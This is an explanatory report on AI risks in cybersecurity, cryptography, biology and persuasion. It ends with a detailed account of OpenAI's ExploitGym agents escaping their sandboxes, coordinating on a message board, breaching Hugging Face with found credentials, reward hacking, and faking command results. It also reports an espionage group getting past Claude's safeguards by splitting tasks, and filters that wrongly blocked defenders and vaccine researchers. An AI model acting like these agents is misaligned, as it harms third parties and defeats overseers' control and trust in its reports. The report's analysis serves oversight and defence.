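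With ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about one time in four, so those two scores alone are weak evidence of improvement. AISI had better evidence from a second range, which imitates an industrial control system. The April version never finished it, while the May version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. In September, The Next Web reported AISI's tests of an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack through a software supplier in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

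AISI's ranges have no active defenders. On a real network, security staff may notice strange traffic and disconnect a machine, or monitoring software may block the intruder first. Setting off alarms has no consequences on the range, so a model can try easily detected methods that would end a real attack. AISI also put weaknesses in the network for models to find. It therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies, of which there are a great many, once it had access to their networks.

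### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 together with Project Glasswing, which lets selected partners use the model to look for flaws in their own software. The public had already learned of the model by accident. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that in late March researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files, including a draft announcement, at public web addresses. The files did not include the model, but a company has to avoid such mistakes if it wants to protect a dangerous product from theft.

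R&D World reports that in the first month about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. These counts come from Anthropic and companies that chose to work with it, and outsiders cannot inspect most of the flaws until the software's makers have fixed them.

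Mozilla reported 271 flaws in Firefox and rated 180 of them high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A serious flaw does not always give an attacker control of the computer, because the attacker usually has to get through more than one of Firefox's layers of protection. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw it had seen. The model's contribution was speed, which matters a great deal when a browser has millions of lines of code and few people are skilled enough to check them.

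Anthropic separately used the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Its progress report in May gives the best evidence on false alarms. Reviewers examined 1,752 findings the model had rated high or critical in severity. They confirmed that 1,587 were genuine, but only 1,094 were as serious as rated. Anthropic had by then reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some of the reports were recent, so the share fixed will have risen. Volunteers run many of these projects, and a model can produce reports much faster than volunteers can deal with them.

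### How attackers have used models

In November 2025 Anthropic reported the best-known case of misuse, an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributes with high confidence to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people stepped in at four to six decision points in each attack. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces and claiming to work for a security company testing its clients' defences.

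Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September, closed the accounts and warned the victims. Claude gave the operators passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so they had to check its results. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic published none of the technical traces they needed to look for the same intruders or verify the story. The 80 to 90 per cent figure therefore depends on the account of a company that sells both the model and the defence against it. The campaign used common hacking tools and a model much weaker than Mythos Preview, which suggests that the model mainly helped a small team handle more targets.

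Amazon's security researchers reported a similar pattern in February 2026. A Russian-speaking intruder with limited skills had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The firewalls' login pages were open to the internet and had weak passwords and no second login check, so the intruder didn't need to exploit any unknown flaws. When a network was well protected, the intruder usually gave up and tried another.

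Criminals have since moved closer to the skills that AISI tests. In May, Google's threat researchers described what they believed was the first zero-day exploit criminals had built with an AI model. It bypassed the second login check in a widely used administration tool. Google warned the tool's maker and thinks it may have prevented a mass attack. These reports show that models already help attackers, but not how much, because nobody knows how many of the break-ins would have happened anyway. They also leave out attackers who use open-weight models.

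### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI's safety framework has two levels of dangerous cyber capability. At the lower level, High, a model removes existing obstacles to attacking on a large scale. Under the framework's 2025 edition, a model reaches the upper level, Critical, if it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, all without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal. Both require far more capability than attacking AISI's undefended company network.

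In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as High for the first time, as a precaution. In August it said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and on 1 September it rated the model Critical. OpenAI set the threshold and made the judgement itself. It has a commercial interest in a reputation for powerful models, but the rating also required it to delay work and restrict the product.

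OpenAI began selling Astra on 3 September, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber functions. OpenAI plans to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak. Anthropic was stricter with Mythos Preview in April, because nobody outside its own programme could use the model.

OpenAI's approach lets hospitals and shops use Astra for everything else, but it relies on filters to recognise an attack. GTG-1002 succeeded by making an attack look like a series of ordinary jobs. The filters can also wrongly refuse an administrator who wants to test her own network but has not yet been accepted as a tester.

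### Anthropic's work on lattices

Models can also find weaknesses in the mathematics that protects data. Much of the internet's security depends on problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. RSA, an encryption method from the 1970s, relies on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which uses shorter keys, relies on a different problem. A large enough quantum computer could solve both, but none exists yet.

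The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published new standards in 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point closest to a given position is extremely hard in so many dimensions. Both use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern keeps the calculations fast. Unstructured lattices are slower but give an attacker less structure to exploit.

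Cryptographers had some warning that models were becoming useful in their field. In July 2026 an Anthropic researcher working with Mythos Preview found an attack that halved the effective key strength of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, CyberScoop reported. Anthropic also published an attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a standard encryption method. Neither result affected software in use, and the cryptographer Matthew Green judged them very different in quality in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). In October OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model, which worried several leading cryptographers, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*.

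Anthropic published four papers on lattices on 30 November, based on work by unreleased Claude models. The main one describes a quantum attack on some structured-lattice problems that is asymptotically faster than earlier methods, meaning that it is faster once the problem is large enough. For a fixed number of lattice components, its running time is quasi-polynomial, growing roughly like *n*<sup>log *n*</sup>, where *n* is the size of each component. The running time of an exponential attack grows like 2<sup>*n*</sup>, which eventually becomes far larger. The constants below are invented to show how an asymptotically faster method can still be useless in practice.

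| Size *n* | Older attack, 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> steps | New attack, *n*<sup>20 log₂ *n*</sup> steps |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2<sup>128</sup> | 2<sup>1,280</sup> |
| 1,024 | 2<sup>512</sup> | 2<sup>2,000</sup> |
| 4,096 | 2<sup>2,048</sup> | 2<sup>2,880</sup> |
| 16,384 | 2<sup>8,192</sup> | 2<sup>3,920</sup> |

The new attack beats the other one only in the last row, where nobody could carry out either attack. ML-KEM and ML-DSA stay in the first row because they keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding components. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), puts the number of quantum operations actually needed to attack even their weakest versions far above 2<sup>1,000</sup>, a number with 302 digits. CIRG consists of 21 researchers from universities such as MIT and Stanford, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's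 AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Anthropic had shown several of them the papers two weeks earlier.

CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether any improvement will make the standards easier to break. It advises organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old methods with far less effort. It also suggests combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and building systems that let engineers replace a scheme quickly. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) tells companies that already use the standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed mistake is more likely than the attack to expose their data.

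Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes critics in the cryptocurrency business who thought Anthropic had frightened people for no reason. Rumours about a broken code had spread for days before the papers came out. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had an early copy, asked why outsiders like him had to reassure the public.

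### The statements of 2 December

Two days after the papers appeared, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography already in use. This may be more serious than what the papers reported, but the agencies did not say which methods were affected or how badly.

The three agencies jointly wrote that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that, in a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries, together with the prospect of quantum computers, a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The two statements are consistent, because a threat can be significant without being immediate or widespread. They sound different mainly because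 the agencies were addressing different audiences.

The joint statement was for the whole economy, where a panic could itself do damage. The NSA was writing to the people who run, own or supply national security systems. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* describes these as systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons and classified data. Such secrets have to be kept for a long time. If a diplomat sends a cable in 2026 that must stay secret until 2051, and a rival stores a copy and learns to decrypt it in 2036, the secret comes out 15 years early. Changing the encryption in 2030 would not protect the stored copy. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

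Military hardware also lasts for decades, and some of it has cryptography that nobody can update after purchase. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) points out that the NSA had set a deadline of 1 January for its suite of quantum-resistant algorithms. The agency therefore had a reason to press its suppliers that month in any case.

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed part of the story in a joint statement published by OpenAI. They said that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, not in a faulty program. The companies had reported them to the government, and these were the weaknesses it referred to on 2 December. The companies also said that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, so the findings are separate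 from the lattice papers. No independent cryptographer has published a check of these claims, because the companies have not released their methods.

The rest is guesswork, some of it by well-informed people. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography in the Go programming language, inferred from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. These curves protect many websites and Bitcoin. According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Google and Mozilla announced the next day that they would move away from one of them, P-256. That fits Valsorda's inference, but they could also have been acting as a precaution. Kobeissi objected that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its own list years ago, so repeating that advice reveals nothing new.

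After a confidential briefing, Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. A few hours later he wrote that "we have time". Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance does not describe any algorithm as broken and suggests larger versions of older methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. This counts against the broadest reading of Prince's warning, because the agency would be unlikely to recommend a method that it knew was broken.

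Bitcoin fell from about $59,300 to about $50,900 after Prince's posts, although Torpey (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*, found no public evidence of a practical way to break it. The fall shows that a vague warning can cost investors a lot of money, but a precise one might have told attackers where to look before anyone had replaced the weak methods. Torpey also reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's models on mathematics that could break cryptography. This may slow the next discovery at OpenAI, but it does not bind anyone else with a strong model.

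### Whether defenders come out ahead

Despite his alarm, Prince expects defenders to win. In an interview for Nolan's *‘This isn’t over’* (2026), he predicted "two years of pretty scary disclosures" followed by safer software, reasoning that models will eventually find all the old flaws. Defenders have the advantage of deeper access to their own systems, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, and a single patch can protect every user who installs it. Mozilla's experience fits Prince's prediction well, since Firefox has paid engineers and updates itself on most computers.

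The prediction depends on the supply of flaws running out. Programmers write new code every day, increasingly with models that also make mistakes, and many old devices no longer have a maker to repair them. Defenders also have to deal with every serious flaw, because an attacker needs only one that works. Of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by May, 455 were still open.

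OpenAI claims that companies and agencies with access to the strongest models have a temporary window to repair their systems before attackers get anything as good. Its length depends on how soon an equivalent model becomes available without restrictions, and Bengio estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models were less than a year behind. If attackers have to wait 300 days, for example, and each repair takes 90 days from discovery to installation, defenders can close every flaw they find in the first 210 days. That is enough time for a browser maker to fix a great deal, but not for a hospital that replaces its equipment every few years. The window would also end early for everyone if a thief stole the model or got past its filters.

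Replacing vulnerable cryptography will take much longer than the window allows. The replacement standards have existed since 2024, so almost all the remaining work is installation. An executive order of June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, until 2031 for signatures, and until 2035 for everything else. Some companies are moving faster. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026) reports that Cloudflare has moved its own deadline from 2029 to 2027, and that 73 per cent of browser connections to its network already use post-quantum encryption. Those connections still rely on older methods to prove that a website is genuine. Engineers had treated replacing those methods as less urgent, because a future quantum computer cannot be used to impersonate a bank today. But the work is already urgent if one of the undisclosed weaknesses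 can be exploited with ordinary computers.

For now, models seem to favour organisations that can repair quickly and attackers whose victims cannot. The US agencies expect criminals and hostile states to have these capabilities eventually, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). Giving defenders early access therefore has lasting value only if they use the time to install repairs. Much of that work is routine. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, responded to the December warnings by telling most organisations that general resilience still mattered. The intruder in Amazon's report got into 600 firewalls with weak passwords, and a second login check, which needs no AI, would have stopped many of those break-ins.

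## What models add to biological weapons and political influence

A programmer can check within seconds whether an exploit works. Checking biological work takes much longer, because someone has to grow living material in a laboratory, and a mistake may not show for days. Experts therefore disagree more about how much models help with biological weapons than about how much they help with hacking. Political persuasion is easier to test, since a model can talk to volunteers much as it would to voters, but the model's effect on an election is hard to isolate.

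### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift is how much better a person performs a harmful task with a model than with the other tools available. Researchers often express it as a ratio. If 20 per cent of people succeed with a model and 10 per cent succeed without one, the uplift is 2.

The ratio depends on which other tools the model is compared with. OpenAI's safety framework compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Most trials compare it with today's internet without chatbots. A developer about to publish a model's weights may compare the model with the best one already public. The same model could show a large uplift by OpenAI's standard and none by that developer's.

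Models look most dangerous on written tests. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about why laboratory experiments go wrong. Leading experts who took parts of it averaged 22 per cent, and novices with models scored 28 per cent. The latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent on their own. The novices used older models, which may explain some of the difference, but a novice can also ask the wrong question or reject a correct answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks.

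Expert red teams test whether a model helps people plan an attack. Specialists play the attacker, or supervise people who do, and other specialists grade the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 exercise in which 15 teams planned attacks with or without a model, and the model made no significant difference (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). In Anthropic's 2025 trial, by contrast, people using Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as those without it. Graders can also approve a plan that would fail in practice, and only a laboratory trial can reveal this.

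These methods can disagree even if all are accurate. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 60 to 80 per cent at each of four steps, but a fifth step depends on manual skill and only one novice in ten manages it, with or without the model. The chance of completing all five steps rises from 1.3 to 4.1 per cent. A written test of the first four steps would show a large benefit. A laboratory trial with 76 people in each group would produce, on average, about one success without the model and three with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

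### The trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind; earlier laboratory trials had ten participants or fewer. Between June and August 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. A random half could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other half could use only the internet, with chatbots blocked. Participants worked alone on tasks resembling the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

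Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance. The group with models did somewhat better at keeping cells alive: 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet-only group, and they did so about six days sooner. They also tended to get further through the other tasks, even when they did not finish them.

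Because so few people finished, the researchers later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that people were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind with a language model as without one. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that language models lowered the chance of success, to 2.62. They put the probability of some benefit at about 85 per cent. This analysis was unplanned, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

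The trial is evidence against the fear that mid-2025 models could turn most beginners into competent virologists in two months, but much weaker evidence against a moderate effect. The team had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the group with models to finish. At the rates the team actually saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's summary, claims no more than "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

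Participants in the trial had some advantages over a real attacker. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, nobody had to carry out the whole process from start to finish, and the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. But participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, as a real attacker could. The trial also provides little evidence about how much models would help trained biologists, who can ask more precise questions and notice wrong answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that even basic university training may make models more useful.

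### Whether newer models would do better

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). One explanation for the weak results in the laboratory is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by watching and practising. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

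Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analysed participants' conversations for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND. The models often gave incorrect advice, including on which materials to use. Models from 2026 advise more accurately, so the trial's result may already be out of date if bad advice caused the beginners to fail, but a better chatbot would help only a little if they failed because they lacked manual skill. Since Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed conversations, only another laboratory trial could show whether better advice leads to more finished experiments.

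Trials with newer models have begun, but the published evidence is still thin. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* deals with the supply of materials, which chatbots cannot provide, while Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a test of planning. Reflection, an American AI company, gave novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with help from either its own model, Beam, or Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. The trial was small, its result was not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. It also compared the two models only with each other, so it could have found no difference even if both helped a great deal. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

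### Why developers add safeguards without proof

OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their safeguards in 2025, before the trial produced any results. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help. It gave GPT-5 the same rating a month later. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could no longer rule out that their models could help novices in this way.

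Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can significantly help teams with more expertise to make novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic applies the CB-1 safeguards to its strongest models. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, although it thought the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". These judgements are compatible because a model can help experts a great deal without enabling a weapon of that severity. But outsiders have little way to check how much help Anthropic counts as reaching CB-2, and trials with novices cannot show this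 because the threshold concerns expert teams.

A precaution can make sense even if the danger is unlikely. Suppose a model would cause an expected loss of 200 if it gave uplift, and a filter that prevents half the loss costs 5 in the same units. The filter is worth having if the chance of uplift is above 5 per cent. A trial that might miss a doubling of the odds cannot show that the chance is below that. Trials are also slow. The participants in the Active Site trial finished in August 2025 and the results came out the following February, after the companies had released several newer models.

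Such filters sometimes block legitimate questions from vaccine researchers and students because they look suspicious. That is a reason to give verified biologists a version with fewer limits, as OpenAI does in the life sciences, and to relax the filters if good trials keep finding no effect. Filters on a company's servers also don't cover open-weight models, so many biosecurity specialists want a control that works whichever model an attacker uses.

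### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Most laboratories buy custom DNA from specialist suppliers. In nucleic acid synthesis screening, a supplier compares each order for DNA or RNA with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer and the purpose before deciding whether to make the sequence. Narayanan and Kapoor support this screening as a resilience measure.

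Many DNA suppliers already screen orders voluntarily. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack supports regulation from a supplier's perspective, because a company that skips the checks can win business away from those that do them. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Mandatory screening would require little of AI companies, since DNA suppliers would do the work, but leading American suppliers also signed the letter.

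The White House issued a national policy on screening on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. It replaces a 2024 framework that also applied to federally funded research but relied largely on suppliers to vouch for themselves. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out the main rules:

| Who | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| Recipients of federal life-science funding | Buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from certified suppliers |
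| Certified suppliers | Screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years |
| New benchtop machines | Refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
| NIST, the federal standards institute | Write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening systems |

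A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy's largest gap is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Someone planning an attack is unlikely to have federal funding. Suppliers may still screen all their customers, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports further criticisms from biosecurity experts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries about sequences too short for the screening rule to cover. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy does not cover machines already in use or ways of altering a pathogen that need no synthetic DNA. NIST also has no guaranteed funding for all this work.

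Congress could extend screening to every buyer. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a bill from Senator Tom Cotton that would have the Commerce Department require all suppliers to carry out screening. A separate bill is before the House, and NTI wants the new Congress to combine the two early in 2027.

A national law would not cover foreign suppliers. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, and proposes that the two governments discuss screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about commercial pressure, because foreign companies that want American customers may adopt American rules. But models could also weaken screening. Most systems check for resemblance to known threats,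 and Gammack warns that AI can help redesign a sequence so that it looks unfamiliar but remains dangerous. Screening therefore needs regular testing against such designs, a task the policy leaves to NIST.

### Persuasion in experiments

Persuasion requires no materials or manual skill, so experiments on it come closer to real use. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The researchers came mainly from Oxford University and the UK's AI Security Institute. In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or a model that argued for it, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about a nonpolitical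 topic.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group, in points | Models' lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary volunteers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching against the model | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the individual volunteers or debaters was reliably more persuasive than the models, even though the debaters chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could earn a £1,000 prize.

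The models' main advantage seems to have been volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the models' replies to roughly human length and speed, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and lost their lead over the coached debaters. False claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones, and participants were poor at telling them apart. A developer could make a chatbot less persuasive by shortening its replies, but someone running an open-weight model could remove the limit.

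In the fourth experiment, the model and professional fundraisers each asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the model raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. People therefore acted on what the model told them, though the sum was small and they had only just received it.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those from the first three experiments who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the model nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

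### From attitudes to votes

A 13-point shift on an agreement scale does not mean that 13 per cent of people would vote differently. Voters usually know more about presidential candidates than about a single policy, and party loyalty makes them harder to persuade. *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Hause Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment before the 2024 US election in which a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of about 10 points.

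The number of people a chatbot reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is. Suppose a campaign in a state with 5 million voters gets 2 per cent of them to talk to its chatbot, and one in 20 of those changes sides. Those 5,000 people move the margin by 10,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points. If the effect fades over several months as much as it did in the British experiments, the margin moves by only about 1,500 votes. That could decide a very close race, but most races are not so close, and the opposing campaign can also use a chatbot.

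Field evidence on ordinary campaigning supports some caution about applying survey results to elections. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact in US general elections persuades almost nobody on average. Survey participants are also paid to stay for the whole conversation, whereas voters can delete the message. However, none of the field experiments tested anything like a chatbot that can answer each voter's objections immediately.

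Campaigns and covert influence operations now reportedly use AI to exchange messages with voters, as Hackenburg and colleagues note. Neither evidence of this use nor the 2026 votes alone can show whether it changed a result. Before the US midterms in November, voters also saw advertisements, news and friends' posts, and their ballots are secret. To isolate the effect of AI, a campaign would have to choose at random which voters its chatbot contacted and let researchers compare their later choices with those of the other voters. A study of false stories or fake accounts cannot replace this experiment because it measures what people saw, not how they would otherwise have voted.

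Rules on persuasion therefore have less evidence behind them than rules on hacking. Requiring campaigns to label AI messages would tell voters that AI wrote them, but studies have not so far found that labels make the messages less persuasive. The companies behind the most popular chatbots may have more influence than any campaign, because hundreds of millions of people already use these chatbots and some ask them about politics. A developer can decide which positions its model will argue for and change that decision without telling users. If outside testers regularly asked each model the same political questions, they could at least detect when its answers changed.

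## Whether developers can keep their own agents within bounds

Safeguards against misuse are designed for cases where a person with bad intentions gives the instructions, but an agent can also do damage when nobody intends harm. If its developer tells it to finish a task and the permitted route is blocked, the agent may take a forbidden one. Account checks don't prevent this, because the person who set the task is often the developer's own employee. The agent may also run on a model that the company has not released and that no government knows about.

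### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI uses ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises, to measure how well its models can hack. In each exercise, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret code. The agents work in sandboxes, which are virtual computers meant to keep them away from the internet and from one another. In 2026, the agents could install software from a shared server inside OpenAI, and they used this server to get out of their sandboxes.

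OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to training runs in May. On 12 May an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note on a server asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so the server became a message board. By 26 May agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the server. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the internet access at about that time, but the people in charge of security incidents did not grasp their importance.

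OpenAI's technical report describes two more warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy use made the server fail. OpenAI found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it, closed the holes it knew about, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The next day agents set up a new message board and got back onto the internet.

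An unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent did most of what followed, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used such credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on dozens of its servers. They downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for several internal systems.

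Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests, according to the company's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026).

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. It announced the breach on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July agents took administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, and an alert that day began the investigation that led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible for the breach. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July the two companies realised they were investigating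 the same event. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

Safeguards on commercial models hindered the defence. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own computers instead.

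### Why the agents did it

OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack and divided up the work. Some ran experiments to gather information for the others, even though doing so could ruin their own chance of passing.

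Hugging Face concluded that the agents broke in to steal the test's answers. METR found that the agents already had the answers, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to generate the secret code for any exercise. But some had read a paper on ExploitGym that describes a second check, on whether the agent got the code in the intended way. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that check worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the break-in could not have improved any agent's score.

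Many of the 898 exercises may have been impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up. They also had practice at cheating. During one of the research model's training runs, agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch, and the training sometimes rewarded them for it. This is reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the developer did not intend. OpenAI left a route to the internet open during that model's training, so the training may have taught the model to look for one.

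According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. One stopped because it had no permission to attack Hugging Face, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused, but over 90 per cent of those that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part.

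METR's account is the most independent available, though OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the seven questions with METR and could remove non-public information. The investigators had six days at the company and could not run the main model. They had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked command results. All the fakes METR saw were small tests, but it could have missed more convincing ones. A company that wants to audit its agents therefore needs records that the agents cannot alter.

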